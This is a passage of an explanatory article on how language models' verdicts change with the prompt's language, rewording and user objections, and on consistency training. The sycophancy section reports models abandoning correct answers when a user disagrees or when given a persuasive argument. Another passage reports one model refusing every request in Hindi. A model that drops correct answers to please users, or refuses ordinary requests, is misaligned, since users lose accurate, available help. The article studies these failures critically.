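Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its verdict on about one post in six, but its net shift was only 2.1 points because flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Most of Ernie's flips went towards leniency, so its net shift of 24 points reflects much more of how often its verdict changed.

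### Which language matters more?

Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language moved the share of writers condemned by an average of 7.16 points on the Reddit posts, while changing the story language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. They conclude that the reasoning language has about twice the effect of the story language.

This holds only for the net shift. On the Reddit posts, changing either language alone flipped about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language flipped more verdicts than changing the reasoning language did (16% against 13%). In a comparison of 13,017 pairs of runs on the Reddit posts, switching to Chinese reasoning made about 13% of verdicts more lenient and 6% harsher, a net shift of about 7 points. Flips caused by the story language were split more evenly between lenient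 and harsher, so they mostly cancelled out.

The factor of two also depends heavily on a few models. When told to reason in English about a Chinese story, Ernie did so 37% of the time on the Reddit posts and never on the Chinese dilemmas. When it reasoned in Chinese under both instructions, any difference between its verdicts must have come from something other than the reasoning language, such as being told that it was a native English speaker. Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 5.17 points and the story language by 3.54, a ratio of about 1.5.

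Two of the published tables also conflict. In the table of verdict shares for English stories, Grok 4 condemned 34.4% of Reddit writers when reasoning in English and 53.6% when reasoning in Chinese, a shift of 19.2 points. The other table gives a flip rate of 12.0% for a change of reasoning language. A net shift can't be larger than the flip rate, so at least one figure is wrong. If the verdict shares are right, the average effects on the Reddit posts would be about 11 and 7 points instead of 7.16 and 3.46.

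Random variation may account for many of the flips. For Nemotron Nano 9B, changing the story language, the reasoning language or both flipped about 23% of verdicts in each case. Two independent effects of that size would together have flipped about 35%. If the model's verdicts instead varied at random on a fixed group of near-boundary stories, any two runs would disagree equally often, which would fit the similar rates. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature 0 and treated the answer as fixed, although Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model can change many verdicts on identical prompts at that setting. Randomness is a poor explanation for the net shifts towards leniency, though, because random flips should go in both directions about equally often.

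It isn't clear why the models were more lenient in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning in characters, partly because each Chinese character carries more meaning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The models may also have been imitating a Chinese speaker. To test this, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. Flips relative to English fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. The test had only 30 stories, so the drops for Qwen and Claude appear to be one story each.

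### Severity and priorities

A model could become more lenient because it cares about different things in Chinese, or because it applies the same concerns less strictly. Li and colleagues tried to separate these using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into a few types. They used care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity, and split authority into family and institutional forms. Five language models scored how far each concern guided the writer of each story, from −2 to 2. The researchers then fitted an equation to each judging model's verdicts:

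$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d s_d$$

$P$ is the probability that the model condemns the writer, and $s_d$ is the story's score for concern $d$. The weight $\beta_d$ measures how strongly that concern affects the verdict, and $\beta_0$ is the model's severity when every score is zero.

For Ernie on the Reddit posts, $\beta_0$ fell from 0.218 in the all-English run to −0.939 in the all-Chinese run. The chance of condemnation for a story with zero on every score would therefore fall from 55% to 28%. The weight on care hardly changed, from −0.76 to −0.80; it is negative because the model was more forgiving of writers who were guided by care. Across models, the rank correlation between the weights in the two languages averaged 0.88 and was never below 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' severity changed while their priorities kept the same order, and suggest that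 adjusting a threshold might restore consistency.

That remedy would work better for some models than others. If translation changed only a model's severity, every flip would go in the same direction. Ernie came fairly close, with 30% of its verdicts becoming more lenient and 6% harsher. Claude's flips went both ways almost equally, so no single adjustment could remove most of them.

Explanations of the same story can also differ greatly between languages. One Reddit writer had told her parents about her brother's secret daughter. The English verdict was that she was wrong to violate his privacy, while the Chinese verdict was that she was not at fault because she had acted out of concern for family truth. Li and colleagues attribute this to different moral frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. But they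 chose the example for its large difference, so the fitted weights are better evidence about typical stories.

### Translating the stories again

Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Chinese versions from Google Translate, because the first translator might have made the writers sound more sympathetic. That alone could make the models seem lenient in Chinese. Eight models completed the repeat experiment. The overall pattern was the same, with the reasoning language shifting verdicts by an average of 7.79 points and the story language by 3.35.

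The average is again misleading about individual models. Ernie shifted by 27.88 points when the reasoning language changed, and without Ernie the averages are 4.9 and 2.9. Reasoning language and story language had about equal effects on Qwen, Grok, GPT-OSS and GLM, while story language had the larger effect on Claude.

The new translations also reduced the average shift towards leniency between the all-English and all-Chinese runs from 5.6 points to 2.6. This difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 7.4 points), but the first translator could also have caused much of the shift. The researchers did not retranslate the Chinese dilemmas. They had also rewritten those from multiple-choice questions into first-person stories, which may help explain why the story language caused more flips there. Since they tested only English and Chinese, the results can't show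 whether Chinese is special or any other language would have a similar effect.

### A judge in two languages

With moral dilemmas, a researcher can't easily tell which of two verdicts is better. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) uses questions with an answer key. Its test, Judge-LS, takes 419 items from LLMBar, a benchmark in which an LLM judge must choose which of two responses follows an instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each instruction and both responses into Chinese, and also produced a version that mixes Chinese and English. It was instructed to keep every mistake, because correcting the worse response would make the answer key wrong.

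Four judges compared each pair in both orders at temperature 0. Their choices in Chinese differed from their choices in English in 11.1% to 14.4% of cases, and their choices in the mixed version differed from those in English in 10.7% to 12.9%.

| Judge | Accuracy, English → Chinese | Correctness flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% → 71.7% | 14.1% | 10% | 4% |
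| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% → 74.0% | 14.1% | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% → 83.3% | 10.9% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% → 86.5% | 10.6% | 7% | 4% |

Yin doesn't report the last two columns, but they follow from the others, as they do for the Reddit posts. GPT-4.1 Mini lost about 10 points and gained 4, so a user who saw only the 6.2-point fall in accuracy would miss more than half of the changed results.

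To test for a preference between languages, Yin had the judges compare the better response in English with its Chinese translation. The right verdict is a tie, which DeepSeek gave 97.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 95.6%, Gemini 92.6% and Claude Haiku 82.3%. When the judges did choose, they picked the Chinese version more often than the English one. Claude Haiku, for example, picked the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English version in 2.6%. So these judges were more accurate in English but did not generally favour English answers.

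Flip rates for translation also need a baseline. Swapping the order of the two responses in English changed GPT-4.1 Mini's choice in 15.0% of cases, slightly more than translating everything into Chinese (14.4%). For the other three judges, the swap had nearly as large an effect as translation. Order had a larger effect in the mixed version, where Gemini's choice changed after 22.2% of swaps, compared with 10.3% in English.

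All four judges lost accuracy, which random variation can't easily explain. Faulty translations could explain it, because every judge read the same ones. A program flagged 19 items with suspicious differences in length or numbers, and leaving them out lowered the flip rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%. The program couldn't detect a translation that corrected a bad response, and no bilingual person checked the full set.

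### Is a flip between languages a fault?

On LLMBar, a faithful translation shouldn't change the correct answer, because the language doesn't affect which response follows the instruction better. The same is true of the forum's rule on medical advice and the urgency of a gas leak. Llama 3.2 1B rated the leak Critical in English and Indonesian, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic. A gas leak is dangerous everywhere, so these differences more likely come from the translations and the model, which officially supports only eight languages and gave a usable rating to at least 80% of the reports in only 14 of the 30 languages tested.

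Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that people, by contrast, judged urgency consistently in every language, but their evidence is thin. They recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, who rated half the reports in English and the other half in their own language. Nobody rated the same report in both, so a changed rating may reflect a difference between two people. The overall spread of ratings was similar across languages, but flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. The researchers also mention that 66.7% of the reports rated Very Low in English received Low in translation, which is a small change but still a flip. That figure appears to come from a table in which no report rated Medium in English kept that rating.

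Moral disputes are harder. One argument for giving the same verdict in every language is that it would be unfair for two people who have done the same thing to get opposite verdicts because they described it in different languages. Most users would never learn that the language had mattered, and those who did could choose whichever language gave the verdict they wanted. If verdicts differ between languages, a developer's tests in English are also a poor guide to the judgements Chinese speakers will get.

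One argument for letting a model's verdicts follow local norms is that the same act can mean different things in different places. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) gives the example of tax evasion. Where taxes pay for public services, evasion is plainly wrong, but where officials steal the money, people may regard it as a reasonable response to a state that has not kept its side of the bargain. Also, if a developer trains a model to match its English verdicts in every language, the norms found in English text become the standard for everyone.

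Powdthavee tested whether models pick up such differences from language. Six models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, rated the acceptability of actions from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Some cases stated that an institution had failed, while others left this ambiguous. Control cases involved private matters such as loyalty to a friend. If models learn speakers' experience of institutions from their language, ratings should differ more between languages in the institutional cases than in the private ones.

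The results give this idea limited support. Ratings varied more between languages in the ambiguous cases than in the private ones, but the main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit cases, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Languages from countries with very different institutions did not reliably get more different ratings either. The correlation was 0.16 with all nine languages and rose to 0.52 only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese, a decision made after seeing the data. The differences were also small, with the standard deviation between languages in the ambiguous cases never more than 0.34 points on the five-point scale. These are average ratings, so they can't be converted into flip rates.

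A small informal test in 2026 found differences that look more like local norms. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company were asked to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for their value to society. Under Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 requests in Hindi. Each average came from 20 runs, so chance is less of a concern than in single-run studies, but the test used only one scoring question, four languages and a short list of topics.

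Even if a model has learned local norms accurately, the language of a prompt is weak evidence about which norms apply. People speak English under many governments, and a Bengali speaker may live in London. One of the Reddit writers in Li and colleagues' study had asked her sister and brother-in-law to stop showering together while staying at her home. The verdict went against her in English but supported her in Chinese, partly because shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the story suggests that the family was Chinese, so the model had apparently inferred this from the language of the translation.

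Li and colleagues see a parallel between the models' leniency and research on bilingual people. That research, including *Your Morals Depend on Language* by Albert Costa and colleagues (2014), found that people often make more utilitarian choices when using a foreign language, such as accepting harm to one person to save several. But accepting such a sacrifice is different from excusing a Reddit writer, and it isn't clear which language would be foreign to a model. The three models that became most lenient in Chinese on the Reddit posts, Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek, all come from Chinese companies. If Chinese is the closest thing they have to a native language, the parallel would predict that they'd be less lenient in Chinese.

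The human research also weakens the argument that flips between languages are justified because they respect local norms. A bilingual person who reads a dilemma in a second language still belongs to the same society, so a changed verdict can come from the language itself.

A researcher could separate the two influences by varying the language and the stated location independently, for example by placing the family in Ohio or Chengdu and telling each story in both English and Chinese. If the verdict changes with the location in both languages, the model is applying what it has learned about local norms, and people can argue about whether it should. If the verdict changes with the language while the location stays the same, local norms can't justify the flip.

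## Does a low flip rate show that a model can be relied on?

Suppose the moderator tries six wordings of the question on 500 posts, and the model's judgement changes on only 2% of them. This result doesn't by itself show that the model reads the posts carefully, that a verdict which survives rewording is probably right, or that the model will keep its verdict when a member objects. It also isn't enough reason for a rival developer to train a model to flip less.

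### A model that always says yes

A program that prints "yes" whatever the post says has a flip rate of zero. In the formulas given earlier, every answer $a_{ij}$ is yes, so every bracket that compares two answers equals 0. The any-flip rate, flips per rewording, the pairwise rate, the mismatch rate, the repeat flip rate and the excess are therefore all 0%, and they would stay at 0% if more wordings were added.

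If 10 of 100 posts contain medical advice, this program judges 10% of the posts correctly. A program that always prints "no" is just as steady and judges 90% correctly, but it misses every post that should come down. The moderator would notice this by checking accuracy separately on posts with and without advice, or by asking both forms of the question, as described earlier.

Some real models come close to this. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded the results of LLaVA-Rad, a model for reading chest X-rays, from one part of PSF-Med because the model was extremely biased towards answering yes.

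### X-ray questions without the X-ray

PSF-Med gives each model a chest X-ray and a yes/no question about it. The results below are for X-rays from Boston and Valencia, and the flip rates appear to count each rewording separately. Two of the models are *fine-tuned* versions of MedGemma-4B, meaning they were trained further on a narrower task.

| Model | Boston, accuracy | Boston, flips | Valencia, accuracy | Valencia, flips |
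|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 84.3% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 10.3% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 89.9% | 4.2% | 82.1% | 7.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3% | 6.7% | 59.0% | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.9% | 9.9% | left out | left out |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.7% | 10.6% | 55.3% | 17.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | not given | 11.5% | 73.2% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 65.4% | 13.3% | 61.5% | 10.3% |
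| RadFM | not given | 36.8% | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | 52.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | 62.8% | 22.8% | not given | not given |

GPT-5-mini flipped on only 8.7% of rewordings of the hard Valencia questions but got 94% of the questions wrong. Guessing would get about half right, so the model must have kept giving the same wrong answers, unless the answer key is incorrect.

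Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether steady answers depended on the X-ray. They replaced it with a plain grey image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They also substituted another patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed. They report both tests for three models.

| Model | Flip rate with the real X-ray | Same answer with a grey image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
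|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the steadiest of the three, but on 85% of the questions it would have given the same answer without seeing the patient's X-ray. Its steadiness on those questions is therefore weak evidence that it reads X-rays well.

But the 85% doesn't prove that the model ignored the images. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding, and a model that reads every real X-ray correctly answers no when it sees a grey image. Its answer would also stay the same for 85% of patients, and substituting another patient's X-ray would change it 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 19.6% of substitutions, so it was using the images to some extent. Its accuracy on patients who have the finding would be a better test.

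Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off in which steadier models tend to rely less on the image. Three models are too few to establish this, and CheXagent doesn't fit, because it flipped most often but relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B. The smaller MedGemma model is also steadier than the larger one in the first table but less steady in the second. The two tables can't cover the same questions, because the grey-image test used 2,499 Boston questions about whether a finding is present, while the benchmark's breakdown lists only 956 of that kind.

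Further evidence suggests that a model's answers can be stable because it uses the image. On 200 questions, the researchers measured how much of the model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of its input) fell inside the area a radiologist had marked as abnormal. The share was 14.2% when the answer was stable and 8.4% when it flipped. However, attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

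They also found a signal inside MedGemma-4B that was strong for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and weak for casual ones such as "Big heart?" Switching it off cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%. The share of answers that stayed the same when a grey image replaced the X-ray also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%, so the model was relying slightly more on the X-ray. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%.

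### Do flips warn of errors?

Matching answers can both be wrong, but flips and errors may still tend to occur on the same items. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested whether entropy, the measure of indecision used in MoralChoice, can warn of both. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to yes, the entropy of its answer is

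$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For yes/no questions, ranking items by entropy is the same as ranking them by the size of the margin between yes and no.

The study tested the version of MedGemma-4B with five fine-tuned layers on 861 questions about Valencia X-rays, each with about five rewordings. The model flipped on 114 of the questions. Entropy predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of one question the model flipped on and one it didn't, the flipped question has the higher entropy 82.3% of the time. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC was nearly the same on 196 Boston questions (0.821).

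A high AUROC doesn't mean that the model is good. LLaVA-Rad without fine-tuning had the highest AUROC on the Valencia questions, 0.95, yet it answered yes to 89.6% of them. It rarely flipped, and its few flips were easy to predict because they were on the items it was least sure about.

A hospital could use entropy to decide which questions to pass to a radiologist. If the model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, its errors and flips would both fall. The counts here follow from the published percentages.

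| | All 861 questions | Most certain 80% (about 689) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 74 (8.6%) | 23 (3.3%) |
| Flips, leaving out rewordings that change or negate the question | 104 (12.1%) | 39 (5.7%) |

The radiologist would read 172 X-rays and catch 51 of the 74 errors, while the model would have been right about the other 121 X-rays. The model was fairly certain of its answers on the remaining 23 errors. A stricter threshold cut errors to 0.6% on held-out questions, but the model then answered only 21% of them.

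Testing for flips as well would catch some of the 23, but not those where the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording. This can happen when the model has learned something false, consistently misreads a certain kind of shadow, or answers yes to almost everything. Catching these errors requires an answer key or a second reader who doesn't share the fault.

Flips can also be false alarms. Before fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B flipped on 74% of the 861 questions but got only 21.3% wrong on the original wording. So at least 71% of its flips were on questions it had first answered correctly, even if it flipped on every question it got wrong. Entropy predicted flips and errors about equally well in the fine-tuned model, but this doesn't mean that flips predict errors as well as entropy does.

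### Does a steady model hold firm against objections?

Huang and Zhang built SycoLens, a test of how models respond to objections, and used it on eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each trial replays a short conversation in which the model has already judged one of 240 moral cases. The user adds one line and asks for the verdict again. A matched control is identical but omits the added line. They measure the effect of an objection as the share of verdicts that change with the line minus the share that change without it.

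Some lines state the opposite verdict, as if a forum member had written "I'm fairly sure this post is fine." Others challenge the verdict without proposing another, such as "I'm not convinced by that." The effects for four of the models are below.

| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion (points) | Hedged challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
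| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Different opinion lines ranked ten of the models in a similar order (an average correlation of 0.82), and so did different challenges (0.88). But the average correlation between an opinion line and a challenge was −0.01. Huang and Zhang calculated the interval around this figure, −0.06 to 0.21, by resampling cases rather than models, so another ten models might give a different result. When the models answered yes/no questions instead of replying freely, the average correlation rose to 0.65, partly because objections made them more likely to say no.

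Because the two kinds of yielding are almost uncorrelated, there is a limit to how well any single score can predict both. If two rankings are uncorrelated, the squares of a third ranking's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. So a flip rate under rewording couldn't correlate above 0.71 with both kinds of yielding, however well someone measured it.

Keeping an answer isn't always good either, because the answer may be wrong. On arithmetic problems, a fairly confident opposite opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points, mostly after it had visibly redone the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

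Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested only harmful flips, from a right answer to a wrong one. They had each model write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU. In a fresh session, the model answered the question normally and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. The prompt included the argument but no statement that anyone disagreed. All seven models ran at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off.

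| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% |

The rate rose by 7.1 points on average when researchers told a model that it had written the argument. Because every argument supported a wrong answer, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even if it also ignored valid corrections. The rate also includes answers that would have changed if the researchers had simply asked again.

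### Rewording and objections on the same items

The direct test would use both rewordings and objections on the same models and items, and measure the two kinds of flip separately. No published study appears to have done this.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told models to think again, asked whether they were sure, or told them they were wrong. In some runs, they also added a reworded version of the question. They estimated that the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematical problems would eventually fall by an average of 12.03 points with the follow-ups alone and 3.97 points when a reworded question was added. Every rewording came with a follow-up, so the effect of rewording alone remains unknown.

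The wording of a case can also affect whether a model gives in when challenged. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) challenged four models on 90 items, each phrased three ways. Whether a model held its position was only moderately consistent across the phrasings of an item.

In the closest study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in three ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Retellings changed the point of view, for example from first to third person. Persuasive cues added lines such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing." These cues test whether someone's opinion can sway the model, although they are part of the story rather than objections to a verdict it has already given.

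| Model | Surface edits | Retellings | Persuasive cues | Stories where three identical runs didn't all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Ranked by flip rate, the four models fall in exactly opposite orders for retellings and persuasive cues. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest when the point of view changed and the most easily swayed by the cues. With four models, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in 24, and the models' flip rates for persuasive cues differ by only 2.1 points. The result is a reason to measure both kinds of stability, but it doesn't show a trade-off between them.

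Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the effect of surface edits as largely within the models' own random variation. Their baseline is too high for this comparison. It counts every story on which three runs of the same prompt didn't all agree, whereas a flip is counted only when one new answer differs from the majority of those runs. If a story has two competing verdicts, repeating the prompt would produce flips at between a third and two thirds of the baseline rate. For GPT-4.1, the expected flip rate is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits. For DeepSeek V3, it is 4.5% to 8.9%, so the 8.2% for surface edits could be random variation.

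### Near-boundary items can decide the ranking

Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on every moral case 21 times before raising any objection. They compared cases on which all 21 answers agreed with near-boundary cases, on which at least four answers differed from the majority. The fairly confident opposite opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on the near-boundary cases, and the hedged challenge had an effect 36.5 points larger. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion raised the flip rate 91.7 points above the control on its ten near-boundary cases, compared with 25.5 points over all 240 cases. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its verdicts didn't change on either kind of case.

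Firm items still matter, because there are so many of them. They accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. An overall score is therefore a weighted average of the effects on different kinds of item. The same arithmetic applies to flips under rewording. If a share $x$ of the items is near the boundary, and a model flips on a share $f_n$ of those and $f_s$ of the others, its flip rate is

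$$F = x f_n + (1-x) f_s$$

Suppose model A flips on 30% of near-boundary items and 4% of firm ones, while model B flips on 50% and 1%. For simplicity, assume the same items are near the boundary for both models.

| Near-boundary items in the test | Flip rate of A | Flip rate of B | Steadier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 5.9% | B |
| 30% | 11.8% | 15.7% | A |

The ranking reverses because the second test has more near-boundary items, not because either model behaves differently. The models tie when about 13% of the items are near the boundary. B looks better if the forum's moderator tests both models on ordinary posts, since most of these clearly do or don't contain medical advice. But A is probably the better choice if the moderator plans to use the model only on posts that members have disputed.

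In practice, different items are near the boundary for different models, so a model can flip less often than another on both near-boundary and firm items and still have a higher overall flip rate. Suppose model C flips on 40% of its near-boundary items and 2% of its firm ones, and model D on 50% and 3%. If 30 of 100 posts are near the boundary for C and only 10 for D, C's flip rate is 13.4% and D's is 7.7%. Whether D's firmness is good depends on whether the posts are really clear, because a model can also be firm on a case that experienced moderators would call borderline.

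### Does training a model to flip less improve it?

In *consistency training*, developers train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) did this without an answer key. They put each item to a model in 4 to 15 wordings, took the majority answer as correct, and trained the model to give that answer to all of them. They also trained it to bring its probabilities on wordings where it was less certain or gave a different answer closer to those on the wordings where it most confidently gave the majority answer.

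Whether training a model towards its majority answer raises accuracy depends on how often that answer is right. Suppose a model judges 100 posts in five wordings each. On 80 posts it is right on four wordings, and on the other 20 it is right on two, so its accuracy is 72%. If training made it always give its majority answer, accuracy would rise to 80%. But if there were 50 posts of each kind, the same training would lower accuracy from 60% to 50%. The flip rate drops to zero in both cases, so without an answer key the developer can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

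In the experiments, the majority was usually a good guide. Across 11 sets of language tasks, the training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's pairwise flip rate by 11.6 points on average. Its F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, rose by 8.9. For Llama-3.2-3B, the flip rate fell by 14.2 points and F1 rose by 8.0.

The exceptions were mainly on tasks where the models did poorly. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's flip rate fell from 15.0% to 13.0%, but its F1 also fell, from 11.5 to 10.0. An F1 of 11.5 with a flip rate of only 15% suggests that Qwen was giving the same answer to most questions even before the training. Llama's flip rate on WiC fell from 40.5% to 34.9%, and its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

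Training with correct answers doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy either. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate each question, write a rewording of it and check that they would choose the same option again. To measure consistency, Choi took the standard deviation of each item's accuracy across three wordings and averaged it over the items. The table shows this average in points, converted back from Choi's logarithmic score.

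| Model, mathematical problems | Accuracy, before → after | Average variation between wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. Only Qwen improved on both measures. On general knowledge, all three models improved on both, with accuracy rising by about 2 to 4 points.

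Llama's gain in consistency is hard to interpret because Choi's benchmark includes only questions on which this same model had done well with some wordings and worse with others. Almost any change to the model would probably have made it look steadier on the questions where it had been least stable.

The medical fine-tuning has a similar problem. According to Sadanandan and Behzadan, training five layers of MedGemma-4B for both consistency and accuracy cut its flips on the 861 Valencia questions from 74% to 13% and raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 91.4%. But the questions come from a "flip bank", and the original model flipped on them unusually often. On the full Valencia collection, it flipped on 13.1% of rewordings, with about four rewordings per question, so it flipped at least once on at most about 52% of the questions. If the researchers chose the 861 questions because the original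 model had flipped on them, part of the drop would have appeared after almost any retraining.

On the 196 Boston questions, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.6%, a loss of 8 right answers that could be chance. A more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on the random starting point of the training. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained five copies with the same method, and their accuracy on the Valencia questions ranged from 52% to 92%, so the version that scored 91.4% was close to the best of the five. A hospital that repeated the training would have to check its own copy's accuracy on its own X-rays before using it.
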